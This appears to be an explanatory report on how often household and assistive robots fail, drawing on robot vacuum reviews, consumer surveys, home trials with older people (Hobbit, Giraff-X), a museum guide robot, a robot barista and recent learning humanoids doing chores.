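Honig and colleagues also trained BERT, an early language model, to identify vacuum reviews that describe a failure. On reviews it had not seen before, it was right 89% of the time about whether the review described any failure, and 87% of the time about technical failures.

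The model was 78% accurate at detecting interaction failures and 77% accurate at detecting service failures, in a test set artificially balanced so that half the reviews contained the failure in question. In the full set of reviews, only about a fifth did. At that rate, roughly half of the reviews the model flagged for an interaction failure would be false alarms. A company could use it to pick out reviews for someone to read, but not to count interaction failures.

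### A survey of 379 Roomba owners

Reviews rarely describe how people use a robot from week to week. Sung, Grinter and colleagues surveyed 379 Roomba owners online about this for *Housewives or Technophiles?* (2008). More than 90% of the answers came through the San Francisco pages of the classified-ads site Craigslist. The researchers offered a $5 Starbucks gift card and received over 400 responses in less than seven hours.

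The respondents were 194 women and 181 men. Most were in their twenties, 90% had a university degree, and 48% had a technical education, job or hobby. Some men seem to have taken up vacuuming because of the robot. Of 89 men who lived with other people and were now the main user of the Roomba, only 27 had been responsible for vacuuming before.

People vacuumed more often with the robot. The number of households that vacuumed daily rose from 22 to 37, and the number that did so monthly or less fell from 46 to 22. But about 64% of owners still vacuumed partly by hand, for instance on stairs, in corners or to pick up pet hair. Almost half (48%) had altered their homes for the robot, some before they first ran it.

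Owners rated their satisfaction from 1 ("Horrible") to 7 ("Heavenly"). The averages that Sung and colleagues report for different groups imply an overall average of about 4.7, which is only slightly above the middle of the scale. Satisfaction depended on how much work was left over:

| Extra vacuuming by hand | Owners | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 135 | 4.96 |
| Rarely | 58 | 5.13 |
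| Occasionally | 136 | 4.54 |
| Always | 45 | 3.63 |

Households with children were somewhat more satisfied than those without (4.93 against 4.53). The 87 people who had named their Roomba were also somewhat more satisfied than those who had not (4.99 against 4.57), though here too it is unclear which caused which. They made up 23% of the sample, about half the share in the Atlanta home visits, which adds to the suspicion that the visits encouraged naming.

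Some of the answers are doubtful. The respondents were mostly young, yet 47 reported owning a robot mower, 11 reported owning an ironing robot that cost over $1,000, and 13 reported owning Paro, a robot seal designed for nursing homes. Some people may have ticked boxes at random to get the gift card. Sung and colleagues emailed a 19-year-old who claimed to own almost every robot on the list, and he replied that nearly all had been gifts.

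### Fault rates from consumer organisations

Consumer organisations run much larger surveys. The most detailed recent figures come from Consumer Reports' *Most and Least Reliable Vacuum Cleaners*. This American non-profit asked its members about 165,569 vacuums of all types, bought new between 2016 and 2026. It gives no separate count for robots, but it does list the share of them with each problem:

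| Problem | Robot vacuums | Robot vacuum-mops |
|---|---|---|
| Hair tangled in the rollers | 36% | 24% |
| Battery problems | 21% | Not given |
| Clogs | 15% | 16% |
| Dirty filters | 14% | 10% |
| App or online functions | 13% | 17% |
| Wi-Fi connection | 12% | 13% |

Consumer Reports suggests that vacuum-mops have fewer problems partly because people haven't owned them as long. Ordinary vacuums get tangled too, but less often (24% of uprights and 16% of canister models).

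Most of these problems are not breakdowns, since an owner can cut hair off a roller in a few minutes. A dead battery is closer to a breakdown, and Consumer Reports' *2 Best Robot Vacuums of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed* reports that the batteries of 14% of Eufy robot vacuums had died. Eufy still came near the top for predicted reliability, an estimate of how likely a brand's robots are to develop problems by the fourth year. The estimate for other vacuums runs to the fifth year, so a robot and an upright with the same predicted rate would not be equally reliable.

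iRobot got a middling rating for reliability and a below-average one for satisfaction in the American survey. It did worse in New Zealand, where Wall (2026), in *Most and least reliable vacuum cleaners for 2026*, reports low scores for both. Wall's figures come from a Consumer NZ survey of nearly 9,000 people about products bought in the previous five years. Even with that many people, only three brands of robot vacuum had enough responses for a rating.

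Surveys about faults can also miss poor cleaning, since a robot that cleans badly could still run for years without a fault. BEUC (2024), the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, cites tests by the British organisation Which? that found some robot vacuums picked up just 4% of the dust from carpets.

Figures for robot mowers are much harder to find. Brown, in *Which lawn mower brand is the most reliable?*, reports a February 2024 Which? survey of 3,833 mowers, but the brand results cover only corded, cordless and petrol mowers, not robots. Within five years, 5% of the best brand's mowers developed a fault, compared with more than 20% of the worst brand's.

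Laboratory tests are too short to fill this gap. Which? runs each robot mower for four weeks, which is long enough to judge the cut but not to wear out a battery (*How we test robot lawn mowers*). The German testing organisation Stiftung Warentest rated none of eight robot mowers "good" (Jungfer, 2024, *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"*). Its ratings covered performance and safety, not how many of the mowers would still run after three summers.

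### Which findings survive the biases

The share of reviews that describe a failure is a poor guide to how often robots fail. Honig and colleagues cite estimates that 16% to 33% of online reviews are fake. Suppose a third of their sample was fake. If all the fakes were positive reviews by sellers, 67% of the genuine reviews would describe a failure. If they were all invented complaints by competitors, only 18% would. The true share is probably between these extremes.

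People with strong opinions are also more likely to write reviews, and three-quarters of the reviews gave one star or five. This bias probably lowers the share of reviews that describe a failure, since only 34% of the one-star and five-star reviews described one, compared with 80% of the rest.

The timing of a report matters most for battery problems, which were the rarest type of failure in the Amazon reviews but the second most common problem in the Consumer Reports survey. The two sources sort problems differently, but the most likely reason for the gap is that people often review a robot within weeks of buying it, while batteries take years to wear out. Timing probably affects reports of hair in the rollers in the same way. Reviews are therefore useful for learning about robots that arrive broken or don't work well in a particular home, while surveys of long-term owners are better for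 learning about wear.

The 2008 Roomba survey also covered mostly recent owners, since 79% of its respondents had owned one for a year or less. It probably missed many people who had given up on theirs, and Sung and colleagues wrote that future research needed to include them. Consumer Reports has a similar problem if members leave out robots they have thrown away.

Surveys that leave out people who gave up on their robots overstate satisfaction, so even the Roomba owners' lukewarm 4.7 may be too high. The omission also strengthens the conclusion that extra work is a normal part of owning a robot vacuum, since even among people who kept their robots, most still vacuum by hand and a third have had to deal with tangled hair.

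The finding that buyers mind a broken robot more than one that needs a lot of attention also holds up fairly well. Both kinds of complaint were common and came from the same set of reviews, so the difference is hard to explain by one kind being rare or by who wrote the reviews. The main doubt is again timing, because someone who has owned a robot for a month doesn't yet know how they'll feel about cleaning its brush after three years.

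## Research robots left in the homes of older and disabled people

Unlike customers who write reviews, researchers who leave their own robots in people's homes for weeks can log every command and every metre driven, and then ask the residents what happened. But the robots are prototypes, and the researchers test them in only a few homes, which they pick because the robot has a chance of working there. Residents can also phone the robot's builders, which few buyers of a robot vacuum can do.

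### Hobbit: 18 homes for three weeks each

Between April and August 2015, a European project lent a robot called Hobbit to 18 people aged 75 or over who lived alone. Seven were in Austria, seven in Sweden and four in Greece. *Enabling Long-term Human-Robot Interaction* (Bajones, 2023) describes this as the first time that older people had spent several weeks at home with a robot that could both move around by itself and handle objects.

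Hobbit had wheels, a head with eyes, a touchscreen, and an arm with a gripper. Its main purpose was to prevent and detect falls. It was supposed to check on the person, call for help in an emergency, and pick things up so that the person didn't have to bend down. It also offered reminders, music, games and fitness exercises. People could command it by touch, speech or gesture, or summon it with call buttons around the home.

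The team turned down homes with stairs, high doorsteps, fixed carpets or free-roaming pets. In the homes they accepted, they often had to take up carpets, move furniture and cables, or lay ramps over thresholds. Setting up the robot and teaching the resident to use it took two to four days. After that, residents could phone a contact person at any hour.

After the introduction, the robots still spent 75 of 343 days switched off. For the other 268 days, the team used its own checks, the residents' phone calls and the robots' logs to judge whether each function worked. Bajones gives the results separately for the two phases of the trial. Added together, they look like this for nine of the functions:

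| Function | Days working fully | Days working partly | Days not working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play music or other audio | 235 | 15 | 18 |
| Come when called | 192 | 48 | 28 |
| Go to a chosen place | 183 | 61 | 24 |
| Make an emergency call | 155 | 82 | 31 |
| Follow the person | 40 | 31 | 197 |
| Learn a new object | 28 | 211 | 29 |
| Give calendar reminders | 18 | 147 | 103 |
| Pick up an object | 14 | 87 | 167 |
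| Bring an object | 0 | 105 | 164 |

(The last row adds up to 269 days, so the original counts must contain a small error.)

Bajones's percentages count a partly working day as half a working day, so they are higher than the share of days on which a function worked fully. By this measure, picking up objects scored 23% in the first phase, although it worked fully on only 9 of 140 days.

Hobbit was fairly good at driving to a place and playing music, but it was bad at nearly everything that required using its arm or recognizing objects, the functions a tablet computer could not have provided.

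### What the Hobbit logs recorded

According to the logs, people started the pick-up function 592 times, and 543 of those attempts ended in a cancellation. One Austrian household made 272 of the attempts. The software also recorded a cancellation whenever a new command or an alarm interrupted the task, so not every cancellation means that someone lost patience. The logs don't show whether the robot picked anything up in the 49 attempts that ran to the end. Of the 11 people who rated the function afterwards, nine said it worked badly and one said it worked well.

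The robots also raised many false alarms. They triggered 555 emergency calls by themselves, roughly two per day of use, and the residents triggered another 94, but there was no real emergency in any of the homes. Many of the robots' calls happened because the software mistook movements in the fitness exercises for a gesture meaning "help". The robot might not have helped someone who had really fallen, either. One resident pointed out that she wouldn't be able to reach the red emergency button from the floor.

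The cameras also often registered an arm reaching for the touchscreen as the gesture for "come closer". As a result, gestures appear in the raw log to be the most popular way of commanding the robot, but in interviews almost everyone said that they mainly used the touchscreen and call buttons.

Some failures came from the design of the menus. Hobbit could only bring objects that the resident had taught it to recognise, but the "bring object" button was there from the beginning, so people asked for things it had never learned. Bajones suggests greying out the button until Hobbit has learned an object. In other cases, a message between the tablet and the control software got lost, and the robot waited forever for a reply.

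### Seven women and a robot without an off switch

Researchers studied the seven Swedish participants, all women, more closely than the others. *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) draws on interviews, diaries and hours spent watching the women use Hobbit.

One visit shows why so many pick-up attempts failed. A 78-year-old retired engineer put her glasses case on the bare floor about a metre and a half from the robot, pressed the button, stood two metres away and pointed. After about 30 seconds the robot said it had detected her gesture, and 15 seconds later it said it had found the object. It drove closer, turned its head and said it could not detect anything. She moved the case to where it seemed to be looking and waited another minute. Then she sent the robot back to its dock and picked up the case with her own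 gripper, a simple tool that most of the women already had.

The women also complained that patrols and reminders only worked now and then. The logs, unlike the interviews, showed why. The women often pressed "rest" to send the robot to its charger, but the function was meant for when they went out or to bed, and it stopped the robot from disturbing them. Only six of the 18 users said that reminders worked well. Bajones, who calls the function "break", suggests that the reminders may have been unreliable, or that people may often have pressed "break" to cancel them as they arrived. When a reminder didn't come, the women couldn't find out why from the robot.

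The women could repair little themselves. If the robot lost its position after someone moved the furniture, it ran into things until a developer corrected it. Driving over a ramp could shake the head so much that the camera needed recalibrating. The women wanted to turn the robot off when they went out, but it had no off function they could use. After a full shutdown, a developer had to restart the system and recalibrate the cameras and the arm. Frennert and colleagues argue that continuing a trial for weeks with the same errors is pointless, because participants will only report them repeatedly.

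### Ten robots under remote supervision

A later trial used a simpler robot for longer. It placed robots with 14 people over 65 who lived alone in and around Milan, Italy, and Badajoz, Spain. *User feedback and remote supervision for assisted living with mobile robots* (Luperto, Romeo and colleagues, 2022) reports results for ten of them. Between September 2019 and April 2020, each of the ten had a robot for at least ten weeks, and together they had robots for 132 weeks. The trial excluded homes with pets, rugs or stairs.

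The robot, Giraff-X, had a screen and a voice but no arm. A few times a day it left its dock to find the resident and give a reminder, ask a question to check their mental state, or ask them to step on the scales. It first drove to the room where motion sensors had last detected movement. At fixed points in the room it turned in a full circle, looking for the resident with its cameras. If it didn't find them, it searched the other rooms.

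The system requested these three kinds of task 1,539 times. The robots completed 1,130 of them, failed at 177, and did not carry out the other 232. Luperto and colleagues leave out the 232 and report a success rate of 86%. The rate across all requests was 73%. As they point out, calling off a task is correct when the resident has gone out. But about 7% of tasks were missed because the system was offline, either disabled by the resident or without an internet connection. A resident who missed a reminder because the internet was down would surely call that a failure.

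When the robots failed, it was usually because they could not reach the resident. In about 10% of the tasks it attempted, the robot failed to approach the resident because the person had moved, an obstacle was too close, or the robot had lost track of its own position. Not finding the person at all and not understanding the answer each accounted for about 1.5%. These causes are hard to separate because, according to the logs, the robots' cameras almost never detected the resident in failed tasks. Once the robot was in front of a person, it received an answer 98% of the time, although people found its replies slow.

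The robots lost track of their position 455 times in 13.9 kilometres, or about once every 30 metres. The rate varied from once every 12 metres in one home to once every 54 in another. Likely causes included tables and chairs that people often moved, and rooms with parts that looked alike to the sensors. The robots first tried to recover by themselves, but Luperto and colleagues say that most of the time this was not enough and they had to ask the resident for help. The researchers don't count these requests, but if "most of the time" applies to all 455 losses, the robots made more than 200, or nearly two per home per week.

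Nobody got hurt, and the robots didn't damage any furniture. The team had made them drive slowly and cautiously, which residents appreciated, but the caution also made the robots get stuck more often.

The robot had fewer problems in an earlier nine-day rehearsal in a furnished Milan flat, where only 3 of 116 tasks failed and needed someone to recover the robot by hand. Even the results from the ten homes make the robot look somewhat more reliable than it was. Three robots broke down, and the 132 weeks don't include the roughly two weeks it took to replace each one. The results also leave out two Spanish homes with poor internet connections. One resident dropped out, and in the other home the robot hardly moved for the whole trial. The robot relied on cloud services for speech and for its schedule, so a weak connection could disable it as completely as a company shutting down its servers.

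### A false alarm at midnight

Early in the first round of this trial, a microphone in an Italian man's flat registered a midnight call for help that he had not made. The robot normally stayed on its dock at night, but a call for help overrode that rule, so it set off to find him and confirm the call.

He was in his bedroom with the door closed. The robot searched for about half an hour, got stuck in a room behind a half-closed door, and asked aloud for help, which woke him. He found the robot, cancelled the task and went back to bed, leaving the robot stuck there. Two hours later its battery was almost empty, so it asked for help again, and this time he took it back to its dock.

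It seems no technician noticed any of this at the time. The man contacted the team in the morning, and they opened the monitoring system, a website that showed and stored each robot's position, battery level and current task, along with readings from the sensors in the home. The technicians could replay the night at up to 20 times normal speed, and they traced the episode to the microphone.

Luperto and colleagues had prepared for a false call, for a resident whom the robot could not reach, and for the robot's behaviour at night. But they had tested each separately, and the three had never happened together. They note that such combinations are unlikely in a short test but become hard to ignore over months.

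The technicians explained to the man what had happened and changed the software over the next few days. Changes made in response to residents' complaints during the trial included a ban on talking and ordinary tasks at night, and an automatic shutdown if the battery ran low at night. These should let people sleep, but a robot that has shut itself down can't respond to a real call for help until someone charges it.

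A few days later, the same man reported that the robot had stopped in the middle of the room. He had been watching it because he no longer trusted it, and the monitoring system showed that he was standing in its way. The technicians asked him to step aside, and the robot drove home. Other residents also blocked the robot after talking to it, and learned to move out of its way.

The man stayed in the trial and at the end gave the robot the highest mark for feeling safe while it moved around. Luperto and colleagues conclude that remote supervision made people more willing to accept the robots. This is plausible, and his case supports it, but the trial had no comparison group because every home had the monitoring system.

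The team could not find every kind of failure by replaying the log. Some residents reported that their robot "had gone insane" because it asked what the person next to them on the bus had been wearing. Clinicians had wanted the question as a test of how people talk about their memories. Other residents objected when the robot told them to weigh themselves in their pyjamas before breakfast, because they had already eaten and got dressed. In both cases the robot had done what its designers intended, and the problem only became clear when residents complained. The team dropped the question and simplified the weighing request.

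### Which faults residents could fix

In both trials, residents could deal with visible faults that needed only a push, a press of a button or a clear path. The team had to deal with any fault in the software or hardware.

| Fault | Remedy | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Something blocks the way to the dock | Move the chair, open the door or step aside | Resident |
| Emergency stop button pressed (Giraff-X) | Pull the button out again | Resident |
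| Giraff-X loses its position | Push it to its dock, where it resets its position | Resident |
| Hobbit loses its position | Correct its position in the software | Developer |
| Robot starts tasks at the wrong time | Change the schedule or correct the software | Technician, remotely |
| Robot keeps failing at the same spot | Move its target points on the map | Technician, remotely |
| Hobbit's camera or arm is out of alignment | Recalibrate | Developer |
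| Motor control board or battery fails | Replace or repair the robot | Project staff |
| Poor internet connection | Cancel tasks and warn the resident, which doesn't cure it | Nobody in the project |

Giraff-X's most frequent serious fault was probably losing track of its position. How easily this fault could be fixed depended on the robot's design. Giraff-X reset its position whenever it reached the dock, so a resident with no technical knowledge could correct the error, whereas the same fault in Hobbit required a call to the developers.

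Remote repair proved useful in 2020, when lockdowns in Italy and Spain prevented visits. All the residents who were asked agreed to carry on, and the team supported them remotely until the study ended. The contractors who supervised the robots in Spain had not helped develop them and had received only a couple of briefings. They relied on the monitoring system to learn how the robots worked, and afterwards called it essential.

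But a resident must be fit and willing to push a heavy machine, and awake when it needs help. In their 2026 review of robots in aged care, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that recovering from a fault should not require technical expertise. They also want researchers to report measures besides accuracy, such as false alarms per day, recovery time and extra work for staff. Only some of these figures are available for the older trials. Hobbit raised about two false alarms a day, and replacing a broken Giraff-X took about two weeks. Luperto and colleagues don't say how many hours their technicians spent on ten robots, so it's impossible to tell whether anyone could afford the same service for ten thousand.

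### When the user steers the robot

Hobbit and Giraff-X drove themselves, and people noticed faults afterwards. When a disabled person instead steers a robot arm continuously, for instance with a joystick or a head-worn device, they supervise it as they control it. If the gripper drifts to the left of a cup, the user sees it and steers right, so the error may never become a recorded failure.

When the user controls the robot, a success rate is harder to interpret because it measures the person and the machine together. A practised user can get good results from a clumsy robot arm that might be useless to someone who tires quickly. Continuous control also takes effort. A person who guides every spoonful of a meal can't look away from the spoon for long, even though they have gained independence from a carer.

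Hobbit's pick-up function had the opposite problem. The retired engineer could see that the robot was looking in the wrong place, but she couldn't turn it slightly to one side, so she could only move the glasses case. With faults like this, a few seconds of steering might have let the robot finish the task. Most Hobbit users found it too limiting that the robot could only travel between preset points, and some asked for voice or remote control with simple commands such as left, right, forward, reverse and stop.

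In the Luperto trial, a carer could steer the robot from a web page, but normally only with the resident's permission. After a call for help, the robot would first find the resident and confirm the call, and then the carer could take over. With some humanoids, a company's remote operator can take over in much the same way.

### Help from strangers in a museum

A robot in a public place has many more potential helpers than one in the home of a person living alone. Lindsey is a tour guide robot that has worked in a museum in Lincoln, England, since 2018. Del Duchetto, Kucukyilmaz and Hanheide, in *In-the-Wild Failures in a Long-Term HRI Deployment*, counted 11,325 failures between January 2019 and October 2022. Half of these were visitors walking away or ending the interaction early, which may only mean that they had seen enough. The other 5,661 were faults in which the robot asked people nearby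 for help:

| Fault | Number | Someone tried to help | The help worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 3,525 | 91% | 91% |
| No way past an obstacle | 1,631 | 67% | 43% |
| Emergency button pressed | 340 | 49% | 49% |
| Lost its position | 121 | 32% | 6% |
| In an area closed to the robot | 44 | 34% | 0% |

Overall, visitors resolved 72% of these faults. They did best with the bumper, which only required giving the robot a slight push. When the robot lost its position, it asked them to find a member of staff to take it back to its charging station, and this almost never solved the problem before the tour ended. Del Duchetto and colleagues suggest that simple requests are easier to understand and take less effort. Releasing the emergency button is also simple, but only half the visitors did it, perhaps because some of them had pressed it on purpose.

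Lindsey also lost its position far less often than the robots in homes. It had driven over 1,300 kilometres by the time of the report, with roughly one recorded loss every 10 kilometres, compared with one every 30 metres for Giraff-X. The two teams probably didn't define a loss in the same way, and Lindsey's distance and failure figures cover slightly different periods. Still, the gap is so large that the setting must explain part of it, since people move kitchen chairs far more often than museum cases.

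### A coffee robot that needed staff

A robot can be hard to keep running even with staff close by. Wilson, Robb and colleagues (*Faulty Coffees*, 2026) set up a robot barista for five weeks in the bistro of a housing complex for people over 50 in Stockton, England. It was a talking head connected to a coffee machine, and residents could have one free coffee a day. They named it Basil after the hotel manager in the sitcom *Fawlty Towers*.

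Wilson and colleagues wanted to find out whether people would come back more often if the robot, Basil, told them facts as short stories, but too few people came back to answer the question. Basil served 44 coffees to 32 people. The researchers report that 23 of them used it only once, though their other figures imply 24. Residents also lost or shared their loyalty cards, so these numbers may be wrong.

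Residents had plenty of reasons not to return. At lunchtime the bistro was so loud that they and the robot struggled to hear each other. The first coffees were lukewarm. One resident took the cup away too early and got no coffee, and another never got one because the robot couldn't hear them. The text on the tablet was too small for many residents. According to a member of staff, the residents knew two types of coffee, black and white, but the menu offered drinks such as macchiato.

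The team had set up the system to alert them to errors, and they could fix the robot and its laptop remotely. But in the second week the coffee machine broke down, and a researcher had to come and repair it. The instructions for switching the system on in the morning also left out a step, which confused the staff.

Basil was supposed to give the bistro staff more time to talk to residents. Instead, they had to repeat what it said and help people with the tablet. The researchers learned about this extra work by interviewing two of the staff, and a log that only counted coffees would not have shown it.

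There were too few repeat visits to tell how much the faults mattered. Some residents didn't drink much coffee, and others found it quicker to get a cup the usual way. But Wilson and colleagues are probably right that people who had come out of curiosity were unlikely to try the robot again after it failed.

### How long people kept using the robots

The novelty effect that the Atlanta researchers saw with the Roomba was at least as strong here. The women in Sweden used Hobbit often at first, then went back to their usual routines. They mainly brought it out to show visitors. When they were alone, they tested it once a day or every few days because they thought the researchers expected them to. The excitement lasted only a few days for the one woman who had never used a computer.

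The diaries and observations showed that much of the women's regular use of the robot was a courtesy to the researchers. A log of daily commands would have shown only the regular use. The courtesy was also easy to miss in interviews, because the women still spoke warmly about robots. They believed that robots would be part of elder care in the future and that people older and lonelier than themselves would need them. They themselves used the television, computer and gripper they already had.

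The logs from all three countries fit this picture only loosely. Only six of 16 households tapped the screen more often in the second phase of the trial than in the first. But the second phase had slightly fewer days of use, and Bajones warns that logs from the later stages were more likely to be missing. One Swedish log contains only seven touchscreen commands in three weeks, and the log alone doesn't show whether the woman ignored the robot or the robot failed to save her commands.

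Before using Hobbit, participants expected it to be something like a friend or a pet, but by the middle of the trial they no longer saw it that way. On a questionnaire about emotions in dealing with robots, 10 of 16 people were more negative after the trial than before. No participant said Hobbit made them feel safer at home. Most missed it for a day after it left, and were then rather glad to put their carpets and furniture back.

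It isn't clear how much of the decline came from novelty wearing off and how much from frustration with a robot that didn't work. In Stockton, a member of staff thought the residents had "seen it, done it, got the t-shirt", but the broken coffee machine probably contributed too. To separate the two causes, researchers would need a reliable robot and a long trial. Three weeks is too short, since the Atlanta households took about two months to settle into a routine. Some newer trials are still small. *A Deployable Architecture for Robot-Mediated Tasks (DART)* (Kian, Ignatova and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week home trial, with only four participants, of a small robot designed to guide anxious university students through therapy exercises.

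The Luperto trial was long enough for the novelty to wear off, and Luperto and colleagues believe that people can still like such a robot after that. They credit its discreet presence, as it did only a few tasks a day, during working hours. When the robot approached people and got an answer, they agreed to the task about nine times out of ten and otherwise asked it to come back later. But this is an average over the whole trial, so it doesn't show whether people became less willing over time. And because the robot started most of the conversations, it would have kept visiting people who had lost interest.

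Better evidence comes from one Italian participant who chose to keep the robot. After the trial officially ended, during the lockdown, this person asked the team to leave the system on and keep maintaining it, and had it for another two months. The participant told the team that the robot was "of great support during the difficult time", but in the final questionnaire had rated their comfort while it moved around at only 2 out of 5.

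## How often learning robots finish household chores

The Hobbit robot's pick-up function worked fully on only 14 of 268 days. Robots for chores have since become much better at handling objects, and the leading ones learn their movements from examples. These run on a robot foundation model, a neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to control a robot in many tasks. In September 2026, humanoids running one such model finished 56% of their attempts at three chores in homes new to them. Their usefulness to a household depends on what happens in the attempts they don't finish.

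### From camera image to movement

Many of these systems are vision-language-action models, which Anthropic describes as mapping camera images and an instruction directly to the motions of a robot arm. *Habilis-β* (Tommoro Robotics, 2026) describes one such model, which takes in pictures from several cameras, the current position of the robot's joints, and an instruction such as "put the towel in the basket". One part of the network combines the pictures with the words. Another part, the action expert, produces a short series of movements called an action chunk. The robot carries out the chunk, takes new pictures and starts again.

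The action expert produces movements by removing noise. In training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and some random noise *ε* and mixes them:

*x* = *τε* + (1 − *τ*)*a*

Here *τ* is the share of noise, between 0 and 1. The network receives this mixture, the pictures and the instruction, and must predict *ε* − *a*, the direction from the movement to the noise. In use, it starts from pure noise and goes the opposite way in steps until a usable movement is left. Tommoro cut the number of steps from ten or more to two so that the robot could look again more often.

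Figure, a Californian humanoid maker, divides the control of its robots into layers that run at different speeds. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* describes three layers in the company's Helix 02 model. The top layer interprets a command such as "carry the bowls to the counter" and plans the sequence of actions. The middle layer turns this plan into whole-body movements 200 times a second, and the bottom layer executes them 1,000 times a second.

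Robots learn chores from examples that people provide. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist who designed the Robot Olympics, a set of hard tasks, explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings. Earlier, broader training can use other material, such as simulations or images and text from the web. Figure uses a phone app to record people's own movements for a dataset it calls Index (*Introducing Index*).

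### Where the movements go wrong

Some failures happen because the robot cannot see an object. A toy may be behind a cushion, or the robot's own hand may hide the thing it is reaching for. Helix 02 therefore also uses cameras in the robot's palms, and The Decoder reports that its fingertip sensors can detect forces as light as three grams.

A robot can be 10 cm off when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass (Rivière and Denain, 2026, *Where Autonomy Works*). Dishes are even harder to handle because they come in cluttered stacks, can be slippery, and have to go into a rack with only centimetres to spare (Figure, *Helix Loads the Dishwasher*).

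The steps of a longer chore also have to happen in the right order. To make a bed, a robot has to pull up the duvet on one side, then walk round and pull up the other. If it loses track of which step it is on, it can do each movement correctly and still leave the bed unmade.

Robots have trouble recovering from mistakes because most of the recorded examples they learn from end in success and rarely include the situation just after a mistake, such as a towel on the floor. In early experiments, Tommoro found that models with a high success rate on single attempts could get worse quickly when they had to repeat the task without a fresh start. But robots can learn some corrections. In Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*, a robot that picked up several towels at once put the extra ones back.

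The last problem is transfer, meaning success in homes or with objects that were not in the training data. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds robot foundation models, tested which training data its π0.5 model needed for this. With all its training data, the model succeeded 94% of the time with unfamiliar objects. This fell to 74% without the web data, and to 49% or 31% without one or the other of two sets of data from other robots. With familiar objects, removing the web data made almost no difference (83% against 82%). The full model did better with unfamiliar objects than with familiar ones, so the two tests were probably not equally hard.

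### Epoch AI's assessment of six chores

Rivière and Denain published their assessment in February 2026 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. They placed each chore in one of five categories, based on the best robot of any shape that was not under human control. In the "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. In "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. In "validated in lab", they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. The two highest categories are pilot and production deployment, and none of the six chores reached either.

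| Chore | Category | What robots had done | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | Folded T-shirts, towels and jeans, some in new homes | Commercial use with mixed clothing |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | Put things away and made beds in new homes | Success at the first try |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Loaded a dishwasher, wiped surfaces | One robot that does the whole job |
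| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | Carried a bag out of a building, dropped one in an outdoor bin | Taking the bag out of an indoor bin and closing it |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Poured water from a can | Hitting the soil instead of leaves and floor |
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Made a sandwich and an omelette | Pasta, salad, and learning new recipes |

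Laundry had the highest reported success rates. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence claimed 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, but 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human help. They put its speed at roughly 60% of a person's, but the robot averaged about 100 seconds per napkin, so the person would have taken about a minute, which seems slow. The same company's robots folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. However, napkins are about the easiest laundry to fold, and a laundry business gets the same ones every day.

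A robot that has completed a chore in a demonstration may still fail at it often. Physical Intelligence's robots completed many of the Robot Olympics tasks within months, which surprised the man who had set them, but their success rate on these tasks averaged only about 52%, according to Rivière and Denain.

The 88% failure rate in the title of Ticong's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (2026) comes from Stanford's AI Index. Overall rates like this are hard to use because they depend on which tasks are tested. The same robots would fail more often if the list included more cooking, and less often if it included more handling of napkins.

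Two parts of the February assessment are now out of date. Rivière and Denain had found no sign that Figure's robots could tidy in new places, but Figure's September trials showed that they sometimes can. Sunday Robotics, which is developing a home robot called Memo, has also reported a higher success rate for laundry than Physical Intelligence's 95%. Its ACT-2 model folded 778 of 785 garments (99.1%), according to 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). Neither result concerns cooking, plants, rubbish or a whole kitchen.

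### Three chores in 30 unfamiliar homes

Figure announced its Helix 2.5 model on 17 September 2026. The company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid robots to tidy the living room, fold towels and make the bed. It had collected no training data in these homes. Before the trials, staff had also set aside toys, towels and bedding that were new to the robots. An AI model, with people checking its work, looked for overlaps between these items and the objects in the training data for the three chores.

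Figure calls this "zero-shot", but only the homes and objects were new. The robots had already practised all three chores elsewhere, as 腾讯科技 explains in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. Each chore also had its own version of the model, so the trials don't show that one version could do all three chores or any other chore.

Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over floors, sofas and tables, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed. The counts below come from Figure's chart, which 박정환 (2026) copied in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*. The comparison model had the same design and chore training, but no prior training on Index.

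| Chore | What counted as completion | Comparison model | Helix 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make bed | Both pillows and both duvet corners at the top, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

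Figure's text gives 9% for the comparison model overall, but the counts in its chart come to 8.3%.

Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure set the rules for judging the robot in advance and gave no partial credit. The robot had one minute for each toy, three minutes for each towel, and one minute for each pillow and each side of the duvet. The corners of a folded towel had to be within an inch of each other. An attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

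Figure ran the trials and published the results itself, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have not been independently peer reviewed. Infobae describes the evaluations as blind, which presumably means that the scorers didn't know which model was controlling the robot, but it doesn't name the scorers. They could perhaps have guessed which model it was, since one failed more than 90% of the time. However, most of the rules leave little to judgement, such as whether a toy is in the basket.

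If all 420 attempts had been independent, the true completion rate would probably be between 52% and 61%. But the attempts took place in only 30 homes, all in one region, so the uncertainty is larger. 极客公园 reports that the robots succeeded at least once in every home, so the successes didn't all come from a few easy ones. Its reporter thought the 30 homes in the video still looked like well-lit showrooms.

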